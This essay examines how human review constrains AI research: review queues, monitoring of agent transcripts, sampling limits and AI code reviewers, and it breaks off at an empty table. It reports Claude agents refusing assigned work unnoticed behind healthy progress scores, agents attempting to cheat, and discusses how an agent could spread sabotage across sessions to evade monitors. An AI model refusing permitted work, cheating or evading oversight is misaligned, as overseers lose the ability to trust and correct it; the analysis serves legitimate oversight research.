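Pistillo and colleagues cite idle time in Claude sessions as evidence that people slow AI research down. Sessions at Anthropic are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input, according to the company's October report *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues. In a session, a person gives an agent a task, and the agent works until it needs an answer, an approval or a new task. The figure's bearing on the pace of research depends on how people use their sessions and on what counts as idle.

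Nights and weekends alone could produce a similar number. If an engineer working 40 hours a week left a session open all week and answered the agent instantly during working hours, the session would still be idle for 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76% of the time.

People also keep several sessions open at once. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes, and its user then needs ten minutes to read the result and reply. A single session would be idle half the time. With two sessions, each would still be idle half the time, but the user could alternate between them and handle one result every ten minutes. With five, each session would work for ten minutes and then wait for forty. The idle share would rise to 80%, yet the user would still handle one result every ten minutes. The user's reading speed does limit output in this example, but the idle share greatly exaggerates how much time a faster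 reader would save.

If a generation consisted entirely of sessions run one after another, and all the idle time were avoidable, removing it would make the generation five times faster. In practice, much of the waiting does not delay the generation. A session improving a charting tool can sit idle all weekend without holding up a training run, whereas one that has found a fault in the training code may hold up everything, even if it waits only an hour.

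When a session is idle, its chips can serve other users. In August, OpenAI reassigned computing power in a similar way on a larger scale, after it restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. The following week, it gave Astra-class models 59.2% less computing power for reinforcement learning. It gave other models 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. Total use of the chips hardly changed, but a good deal of work on Astra had to wait. This suggests that a developer can put much of the computing power to other uses during a safety check, so busy computers don't prove that the check causes no delay.

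### What each limit covers now

People are most likely to set the pace where the computing takes minutes or hours, as in writing and reviewing code, fixing bugs and running small experiments. Anthropic has already reported a bottleneck in code review. Computing sets the pace of large training runs and of experiments that are reliable only at full scale. Safety evaluations and sign-offs on a finished model come after the training run, so they add to the total time if the model has to pass them before it helps build its successor.

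Smaller experiments would make human checks more likely to set the pace, provided that their results held for larger models. Anthropic's agents found a method for supervising stronger models that did not transfer cleanly to production scale, which shows why developers still need large experiments. Faster training would have the same effect as smaller experiments, and so would building a new generation by retraining an existing model instead of starting again. If choosing experiments better reduces the number of rounds, it saves both machine time and the reviews between rounds, but the final sign-off then takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

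A shortage of chips or larger training runs would make computing power more likely to set the pace. Faster chips would make human checks more likely to set it only if developers used them to finish runs sooner rather than to train bigger models in the same time.

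## Review queues when output outgrows the reviewers

The delay in code review depends on the number of changes submitted as well as reading speed. A change that takes five minutes to read can wait all day if enough others arrived before it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows that the wait can grow much faster than the number of arrivals.

### Delay before the limit

Suppose changes arrive at random times and a team reviews them one after another. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

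average time in the system = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of changes the team can review per day, and arrivals are the number that come in per day. For a team that can review 100 changes in an eight-hour day, the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Average time in the system | In working hours | Average number of changes in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 24 minutes | 4 |
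| 95 | 0.2 days | 1 hour 36 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 8 hours | 99 |

Arrivals grow by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom one, but the average change takes 20 times as long. The review itself takes a hundredth of a day, or about five minutes, in every row, and the rest of the time is spent waiting.

A queue forms even when arrivals average less than the team's capacity, because they are uneven. Reviewers who run out of work at ten in the morning can't use the spare hour to read changes that arrive at four. At 80 arrivals a day, they have enough slack to catch up after a busy spell, but at 99 they have almost none. At 100 or more, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows without limit. At 110, the backlog grows by ten changes a day. After 100 working days, 1,000 changes are waiting, and a new one waits ten days.

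The model assumes that changes arrive independently of each other, that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the whole team works like one fast reviewer. It also assumes that every change stays in the queue until someone reviews it, and that the arrival and review rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. Coding agents can easily break these assumptions. If they finish a large batch overnight, waits are longer than the formula predicts.

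Waits are also longer when reviewers specialise. Suppose the team splits into ten groups that each know one part of the code, and each group receives 9.5 changes a day and can review ten. A change then takes two days on average to get through review, compared with 0.2 days if everyone on the team can review anything. Rework adds to the load. If one review in ten sends a change back for another review, 80 new changes a day require about 89 reviews. If one in five does, they require 100, the team's entire capacity.

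Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, describes a queue of this kind at the software company Assembled. After its engineers adopted coding agents, they opened more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review), but the company merged only slightly more of them. The median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16. If the formula holds roughly, the team's spare capacity had shrunk by almost four fifths. A team that started with 80 arrivals a day and a capacity of 100 would lose that much spare capacity with only about 16 extra changes a day.

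### The Harvard study of software firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for this kind of bottleneck using data from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track the work of engineering teams. The data cover code changes on GitHub, tasks in the tracking software Jira, calendar meetings and the use of AI coding tools. The November 14 version includes 445 million such events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

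The economists used staggered difference-in-differences. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they could compare the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay some purchases much longer than others, for reasons plausibly unrelated to a firm's growth. But firms that bought agents as part of a wider drive to ship faster could still distort the results.

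After firms adopted agents, they produced 44% more lines of code and 35.7% more pull requests, but resolved only 13.7% more Jira issues. An issue is a task such as fixing a bug, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. Woodruff notes that the economists call even the 13.7% increase borderline. Earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggested code to programmers, had almost no effect on resolved issues.

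Review delayed much of the extra code. Pull requests took 56.1% longer from submission to approval. They waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, active review took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change.

Volume explains only part of this delay. A fuller queue would lengthen the wait for a reviewer, but active review also took longer, which suggests that each change needed more work. In the August version of the paper, Chen and Stratton report that a larger share of changes needed revisions after firms adopted agents. In their model of software production, AI can speed up coding and also change the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. In the queue formula, extra volume raises arrivals and slower reviews lower capacity, so both reduce the team's slack.

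The delay could have been much worse. A team that receives 80 pull requests a day and can review 100 would receive about 109 after a 35.7% increase, and its backlog would never stop growing. The firms in the study seem to have avoided this partly by moving people into review. Woodruff reports the economists' estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were still catching faults.

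Days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to a flood of code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the study. Woodruff points out, however, that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most. Bug reports also don't measure outages. One of the 21 people the economists interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required senior approval for all such code.

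The results changed during 2026 as the data grew. Jellyfish's preliminary version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and the August and November versions used much larger samples.

| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers | About 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
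| Lines of code after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests after adopting agents | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues after adopting agents | Small increase, not statistically significant | +13.7%, borderline |

Both versions identify code review as the bottleneck, but the November version weakens the claim that agents had produced no detectable gain in finished work. The August version ruled out a gain of more than 12%, and the November estimate is slightly above that. Five more months with improving agents may explain the difference, but the set of firms also changed, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable.

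In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no evidence that the average size of an issue had changed, as it would have if firms were resolving the same number of issues but making each one bigger. They measured size by using machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They also found no significant effect on employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total staff.

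Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that large gains in coding shrink on the way to finished software, and they attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that neither can easily replace the other. In the standard economic formula, if both kinds of effort matter equally at the start, doubling AI effort alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. Review may not be the only obstacle, though. App marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use, a problem that faster review would not solve.

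A short review queue doesn't prove that reviewers are keeping up, because they may be reading less. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends.

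Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey is weaker evidence than the Harvard data, partly because its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

### From software firms to AI laboratories

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that code review had become a bottleneck as its staff pushed more code across the organisation. The amount of code each engineer merged per day had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer, reaching eight times the 2024 level. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

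If people still read every line at their old speed, an engineer who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would now need eight. No company can make up that difference by asking reviewers to work a little harder. Anthropic's account confirms that the bottleneck exists, but the company published no figures for how long changes wait or how many hours people spend reading them.

The increase at Anthropic is far larger than the 44% in the Harvard study, partly because the study averages over everyone at a firm that has adopted agents, including people who rarely use them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that almost everyone at OpenAI uses the company's coding agent, Codex. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that text never becomes code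 that anyone needs to review, so the review load did not necessarily grow fiftyfold. But the growth in tokens suggests that research staff at an AI laboratory use agents much more heavily than the average engineer in the Harvard data.

Laboratories could also have shorter queues than ordinary firms, because they have early access to the best AI reviewers and much of their code is for experiments that they will run once and discard. A bug in such code may waste an afternoon without reaching a customer. But a flaw in training or monitoring code can affect every later model, so laboratories have more reason to review that code slowly.

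A software firm also resolves an issue once its code goes into use, while an AI laboratory's code still has to produce a useful experiment and eventually a better model. The Harvard study is therefore good evidence that faster coding can fill a review queue, but its 56.1% figure is a poor estimate of the delay at an AI laboratory. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the queue has not stopped research from speeding up.

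### From a flag to a fix

People who review the conduct of agents face a queue too, and an agent may go on doing harm while its case waits. Time-to-review-and-patch is the time from harmful behaviour to its correction. It consists of three successive lags:

- The detection lag runs from the behaviour until a monitoring system flags it.
- The waiting lag runs from the flag until a person starts to review it.
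- The response lag runs from the start of the review until someone stops the behaviour and fixes the cause.

In the incident OpenAI disclosed, these lags were at most 15 minutes, three minutes, and two and a half hours up to the shutdown, with the last making up about nine tenths of the total. A shutdown doesn't necessarily fix the fault that allowed the behaviour, so the full time-to-review-and-patch may have been longer.

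More reviewers could have cut the waiting lag in that incident by three minutes at most. With a large backlog, the waiting lag would matter far more than the other two. Suppose 5,000 flags are waiting and people can review 50 a week. Clearing them would take 100 weeks, so if reviewers took the flags in order, the average one would wait almost a year and the last one almost two. Halving the company's response lag of two and a half hours would make no noticeable difference to the total.

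A developer that finished a generation every ten days would build 70 generations while its reviewers worked through those flags. A careful developer would have to delay the next generation or find another way to settle most of the flags.

This assumes that no new flags arrive. If 5,000 came in every week, the backlog would grow by 4,950 a week and reach 257,400 after a year. A flag that arrived then would wait 99 years for review. To keep up, the company would need more than 100 times its current review capacity, because exactly 100 times would leave no slack for busy weeks.

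Using Anthropic's own reports, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so most never reach the queue for human review. The reviewers may be able to handle more than 50 a week.

Filtering can bring the most serious cases to the front of the queue. In the example with 5,000 flags, a reviewer sees the worst ones in the first week if the filter ranks them correctly. But if it puts a serious case in 2,500th place, that case waits 50 weeks. If it discards the case, nobody sees it, and the company's measured waiting lag would still look excellent because it would include only the flags that reached a reviewer.

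### What to do with a full queue

If work keeps arriving faster than people can review it, a company has to let it wait, hire reviewers, check less or delegate the checking. Pistillo and colleagues mention only the last two, arguing that the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to approve work without proper scrutiny or to hand the review to more agents. The firms in the Harvard study accepted longer waits and moved people into review, but they were dealing with about a third more pull requests, and those remedies become less practical as output multiplies.

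A company that chooses to wait can keep the queue short by limiting what enters it. In the first example, cutting arrivals from 99 a day to 80 reduces the average time from a full day to 24 minutes, but also reduces output by about a fifth. The essay *the final bottleneck* describes Pi, a software project that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people. The cost of engineers' time used to impose a similar limit. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, said in Kerner's report that product managers once filtered ideas before anyone wrote the code, but that review is now the only filter left. For an AI developer, such a limit means leaving some agents idle or giving them work that needs less review, and a rival may not do either.

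Hiring reviewers helps most when each of them can review any change. In the November data from the Harvard study, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, according to Woodruff. New staff would first have to learn the code. People learn a codebase partly by writing it, and they now write less of it. Moving programmers into review avoids some of this problem, but a company has a limited number of programmers to move.

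Checking less has no immediate downside and can clear a queue overnight. Woodruff points out that you can't tell this apart from a real improvement in review by looking at a chart of approval times. The temptation to check less may be strong. In the economists' simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%.

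Assembled built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Suppose 110 changes arrive each day at a team that can review 100, and an AI reviewer handles half of them. People then have 55 to review, and the average time in review for those falls to 1/45 of a working day, or about 11 minutes. In the survey that Kerner covered, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written.

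An AI reviewer doesn't shorten the queue if a person still has to check and approve every change as carefully as before. In the Harvard study, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools by the time of the November version, but people still did most of the reviewing. The saving in the example depends on accepting the AI reviewer's decision on 55 changes a day that no person has read.

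## How much of the work people still read and understand

The quickest way to clear a review queue is to check less, and this leaves almost no trace in a company's records. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the faults rejects 16 changes and lets four bad ones through, while a reviewer who approves everything lets through all 20. Their approval rates are 98.4% and 100%, and either could be taken as a sign that the team trusts its engineers.

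A sign-off works as a check only if the person would refuse to approve bad work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the approvers override. They expect many approvers to do badly, because people choosing among options prepared by someone else tend to approve the recommended one. Economists describe this as having formal but not real authority. Anthropic acknowledged a version of the problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

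Rules that require human approval don't ensure that people read or understand the work. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, called for no AI system to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. An engineer could give explicit approval by clicking "approve" on a change without reading it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that such approval is meaningless unless the person understands the work.

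### From agent activity to a human reader

The best public figures on how much people read come from monitoring agents for harmful conduct. At Anthropic, AI monitors scan transcripts, the records of what agents did in each session, and flag one or two in every thousand, which produces the roughly 100,000 flags a week mentioned earlier. According to a rud.is analysis (2026) of Anthropic's August risk report, the 50 or so left after automated filtering go to the company's AI control researchers, who specialise in limiting the harm a misaligned model could do. The researchers almost always read a transcript within a week of its creation.

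Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the number flagged. If the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week are one or two in every thousand, agents produce 50 to 100 million a week. People read 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and one in every one to two million overall.

These percentages cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Even in principle, monitoring doesn't reach all use of agents, and rud.is notes that Anthropic admits there are simple ways to turn it off. Each session counts as one transcript, whether it lasts two minutes or all night.

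The percentages count only dedicated safety review. Their most important omission is the reading engineers do while directing agents, which covers some of the agents' messages and code. Nobody has published how much they read. People therefore see more than 0.0001% of the agents' activity, but an engineer checking whether a task is finished is not looking for sabotage.

OpenAI has published figures for an earlier five-month period. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions, and that about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to its safety and security teams. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means between 10 and 100 million, the teams received 0.001% to 0.01% of the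 sessions, the same range Pistillo and colleagues give.

| | Anthropic, summer 2026 | OpenAI, five months to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 50–100 million a week (inferred) | Tens of millions in total |
| Sessions sent to people | About 50 a week | About 1,000 in total |
| Share sent to people | 0.00005–0.0001% | 0.001–0.01% |

OpenAI's share is 10 to 200 times higher, but 1,000 sessions in five months is about 46 a week, almost the same as at Anthropic. The shares differ because OpenAI had far fewer sessions in total in the months before March than Anthropic had in the summer. As the number of agents grows, the share of sessions that people read can fall a hundredfold even if they read as many as before.

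No company could hire enough reviewers to restore the old share. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 50 million a week would take about 208,000 full-time reviewers. Reading only the 100,000 flags would take about 420, which is expensive but possible. Whether that would be worth the money depends on how many serious cases the filter discards and how many the monitors never flag.

OpenAI's one piece of reassurance on the second point is that its monitor flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. But employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison gives no information about misconduct that both they and the monitor missed.

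### What a sample can rule out

Reading a tiny fraction of something can still reveal a lot about the whole, provided that people choose the fraction at random. If a share p of all items are faulty, the chance that n random items are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The formula omits the total number of items, which makes almost no difference as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

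| Random items read, all clean | Highest plausible fault rate (95% confidence) | Faulty items that could remain among 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 3 million |
| 300 | 1% | 500,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 500 |

Reviewers can find common errors by reading a small random sample. Anthropic disclosed in August that models' private reasoning had leaked into the calculation of rewards during training, in an estimated 2.7% or more of episodes for two of its models, according to Webull. Such a leak can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a reward rather than reasoning that reveals its intentions. At that rate, a random sample of about 110 episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one with the fault, whether the training run has a million episodes or a billion, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

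With a fixed sample, reviewers can therefore keep a limit on the fault rate without doing more work as the agents produce more. But the number of faults can still grow with output. If output grows from 50 million items to 500 million, the same 3,000 clean items allow for 500,000 faulty ones instead of 50,000.

Checking a sample provides little reassurance when a single fault can do serious harm. To have a 95% chance of finding one backdoor among 50 million items, people would have to read 47.5 million of them. The formula also gives a misspelt label the same weight as an attempt to copy a model's weights out of the company, so a low overall fault rate may not help people judge the risk of the faults that matter most.

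Concealment weakens the result further, because the calculation assumes that readers notice the fault in every faulty item they read. If they notice only a fraction d of the faults, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). If they notice one in ten, finding no faults in 3,000 items rules out only fault rates above 1%, and 500,000 faulty items could remain. An agent that spreads an attack over several sessions, each harmless when read alone, could push d close to zero, and reading more sessions one at a time would then achieve almost nothing.

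Nobody has published a value of d for the people who review AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that outside testers have planted faults to measure what AI monitors miss, but have published no comparable test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. A seeded-flaw test would measure d by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. American airport security already tests its screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto live X-ray screens.

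Monitors and filters choose Anthropic's 50 transcripts a week because they look suspicious, so the formula, which assumes a random sample, doesn't apply. Choosing them this way is far more likely to find sabotage than random sampling. Suppose 1,000 of the week's 50 million transcripts contain sabotage and the monitors' 100,000 flags include 900 of them. Fifty transcripts drawn at random from the whole pool would have a 0.1% chance of including at least one case, compared with 36% for fifty drawn at random from the flags. If a filter ranked the flags well, all 50 transcripts people read could be real cases.

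But no one would read the other 100 cases. If the 50 readings all turned out to be false alarms, the company would learn about the accuracy of its flags but not about the 99.8% of transcripts that had none. The obvious remedy is to spend some of the reading time on a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If reviewers read 50 a week for a year and found no faults, the company could estimate that at most about 0.12% of unflagged transcripts contain recognisable faults. This would reveal a monitor that misses many faults, but not one that misses a few dozen well-hidden cases.

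### Fewer comments per line

People can also open a piece of work without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield looked for signs of attention in the public reviews of open-source AI projects. They covered 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents, with the three quarters to June 2026. Between those periods, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%.

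The share of changes reviewed by at least one person stayed fairly steady, at about 80% for changes without detectable use of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally. The exception was 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools. The share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30% in 2026, though it fell only to about 40% among projects that stayed active throughout.

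Attention to each line dropped much more. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes with signs of AI, and to 46% on other changes. Output per contributor had nearly tripled, so a rough calculation suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

Bodkin and colleagues call these figures suggestive. A reviewer can fully understand a change and have no comments, and AI-written code might contain fewer of the small mistakes that attract comments. The fall among changes without detectable AI use could mean that much AI use goes undetected, or that review is becoming lighter everywhere, as Awan found in repositories with and without agents.

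In the Harvard study of software firms, by contrast, comments per change rose much faster than the length of changes, so comments per line went up by roughly 30%. Paid staff at companies that track their engineering may have kept reading closely while open-source maintainers, many of whom review in their spare time, could not. Neither group works at a frontier laboratory, where review may differ.

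The evidence from inside the laboratories is mostly testimony. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and said that colleagues were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code one or two generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These three people can't represent thousands of employees, and those who post about such things may be the heaviest users of agents. But Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes a similar practice across the company, in which automatic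 reviews come first and people step in only for exceptions.

Understanding is also harder to recover once people have stopped building it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The experiments tested people learning something new, so they are weak evidence about experts reviewing systems they built by hand. But the agents constantly produce work that is new to everyone, and reviewers need to be able to read and debug it.

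### Experts who adopt the agent's choice

The trial behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) gives good reason to doubt the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the trial in full.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty professional analysts each spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating whether an advisory programme had helped the farms of a fictional cooperative. They then had to recommend extending or ending the programme. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity or which statistical method to use, and each had two defensible answers. For every choice, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent had hidden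 instructions to argue for its side honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, whereas an agent with no influence would have matched them in half the cases. When the coin came up for an option, 86% of analysts chose it, and when it came up for the alternative, about 14% did. The coin therefore determined roughly 72 of every 100 choices.

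Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The Transmitter describes older studies with similar findings in other professions. In one, the most skilled readers of mammograms became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. In another, a manipulated asking price swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the estate agents largely denied it.

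When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Both a manager reading such an explanation and the analyst who wrote it would believe that an expert had weighed the options.

The trial was small, and Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent's estimated effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, was too uncertain to distinguish from chance, although its four earlier leanings together predicted 82% of the recommendations. Both answers to each choice were defensible, so nobody made a mistake by agreeing with the agent. The result shows who made the decision, but not whether these analysts would have stopped an agent that was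 wrong.

IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent, compared with 55% of those done without it. It also reports a median time of 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. A company that looked only at speed and error rates would correctly conclude that its analysts should use the agent.

The trouble comes with questions that have no checkable answer, which include many decisions in AI research, such as whether an ambiguous evaluation result is reassuring enough to put a model to work. If every team consults the same model, its leanings will push them all in the same direction, and several sign-offs that look independent may amount to one opinion. The researchers suggest having agents present the best case for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Either would take little time, though a user who has already committed to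 a view may still abandon it, as many did in the trial.

### Tests and results instead of reading

Engineers can reasonably reply that reading every line was never the main safeguard. In the open-source projects, about one change in five got no human review even before coding agents arrived. Software mostly stays reliable because automated tests run on every change, new versions reach a few users first, and people notice when things break. The steady rate of bug reports in the Harvard study fits this account.

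The clearest example comes from mathematics. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. Nobody has to read them, because a computer program has checked the proof. People only need to trust the checker and read the statement of the theorem to check that it is the one they wanted.

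AI research rarely comes with a statement of that kind. A test suite covers only what its writers thought of, and a rising score doesn't show that the work is sound. Webull reports that in an incident Anthropic disclosed in August, Claude agents refused to do parts of an assigned task, and the people in charge didn't notice until a manual review three days later. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the disclosure, says the progress scores looked healthy the whole time. The agents' notebook contained evidence of the refusals, but nobody had opened it. Three days is a short delay today, but in the worked example of accelerating cycles, the fifth generation takes little more than one day of work.

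Judging code by its results also catches accidental bugs better than sabotage. A careless bug tends to show up in use, and then someone reports it. A backdoor that waits for a particular input causes no failures until someone triggers it, so successfully sabotaged code would have few bug reports. Reading the code can miss a backdoor too, but Bodkin and colleagues cite evidence from before coding agents that software with more participation in review had fewer defects after release. This suggests that reading caught some defects that are now left to tests.

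The reply is strongest where people understand the tests and have reason to trust them. A company could then leave most ordinary code unread and concentrate on the much smaller amount that determines whether other work passes: the tests, the code that calculates rewards, the evaluations and the monitors. But agents currently work on these too. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents generate the data and environments for testing new models, then filter, summarise and analyse the results.

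## What AI reviewers catch and what they miss

Giving AI reviewers the checks that people used to do saves time only if people accept the verdicts without repeating the checks. Its value therefore depends on how many faults the AI reviewers miss and whether people would have caught them.

### How an AI reviewer works

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks code changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Such a reviewer typically receives the change, a description of its purpose and a copy of the codebase. It searches for other code that depends on the changed lines, then lists suspected faults, most serious first. An engineer or a coding agent fixes or dismisses each one.

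AI reviewers can check research by comparing it with written rules. In an August 2026 follow-up to its April project on weak supervisors, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of other models. The rules barred the agents from simply copying Claude's own behaviour into those models, and a monitoring agent read every proposed method before it ran. Claude Opus 4.8 also read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. A person could read those 39 in a day or so, but would need weeks to read all 1,600. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

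An AI system can also condense thousands of evaluation results into a page for the person who decides on a release. That person can question anything on the page but can't notice a worrying result that the summary left out.

The AI reviewer then passes hard cases to people, so someone has to define which cases are hard. Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit told Kerner that a change should go to an engineer who owns the affected area if a failure would be serious or spread widely, as with payment logic or access permissions. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves.

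Other firms seem less organised. The survey that Kerner reports came from LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, and was sponsored by CodeRabbit. Of the respondents, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. Nearly half had agents reviewing their own code, but 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code, so AI review was usually done in addition to human review.

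In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI tool flags. This removes false alarms but doesn't find the faults the tool missed. A company could estimate those by counting the defects that reach production, but only 22% of respondents said their company did this.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users. This is a real gain, because skilled engineers had written that code and let it through. But the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds, and a study of past incidents can't measure how many false alarms it would have raised on sound code.

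Yang, He and colleagues ran a larger controlled test in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). They collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change merged, and the other half had escaped review and were found later. The AI reviewers worked without internet access and didn't know that the changes contained bugs. A review counted as a success if the known bug was among its first five findings.

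Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 on average. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had caught 47.7% overall.

In these results, AI reviewers work better alongside people than in place of them. Out of 1,000 bugs in the same mix, people alone would miss 500, Opus 5 alone would miss 281, and both together would miss 179. A company that used both and then dropped the people would miss 102 more bugs, an increase of 57%. The even split between caught and escaped bugs comes from the test's design, although Yang and colleagues found similar numbers of each when they collected them. None of these figures include bugs that nobody has found.

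The combined result also assumes that people review as carefully as before once they have the AI's list, which may not be true. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 defects from Python projects, with much worse results. The best system found about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because all of these defects had escaped the original review and the strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, was older than the best in the other study. GPT-5-mini, which was in both studies, found 33.7% of the defects in this one and 33.4% of the escaped bugs in the other. The set-ups differed,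 so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that newer models explain most of the gap.

| Test | Faults | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
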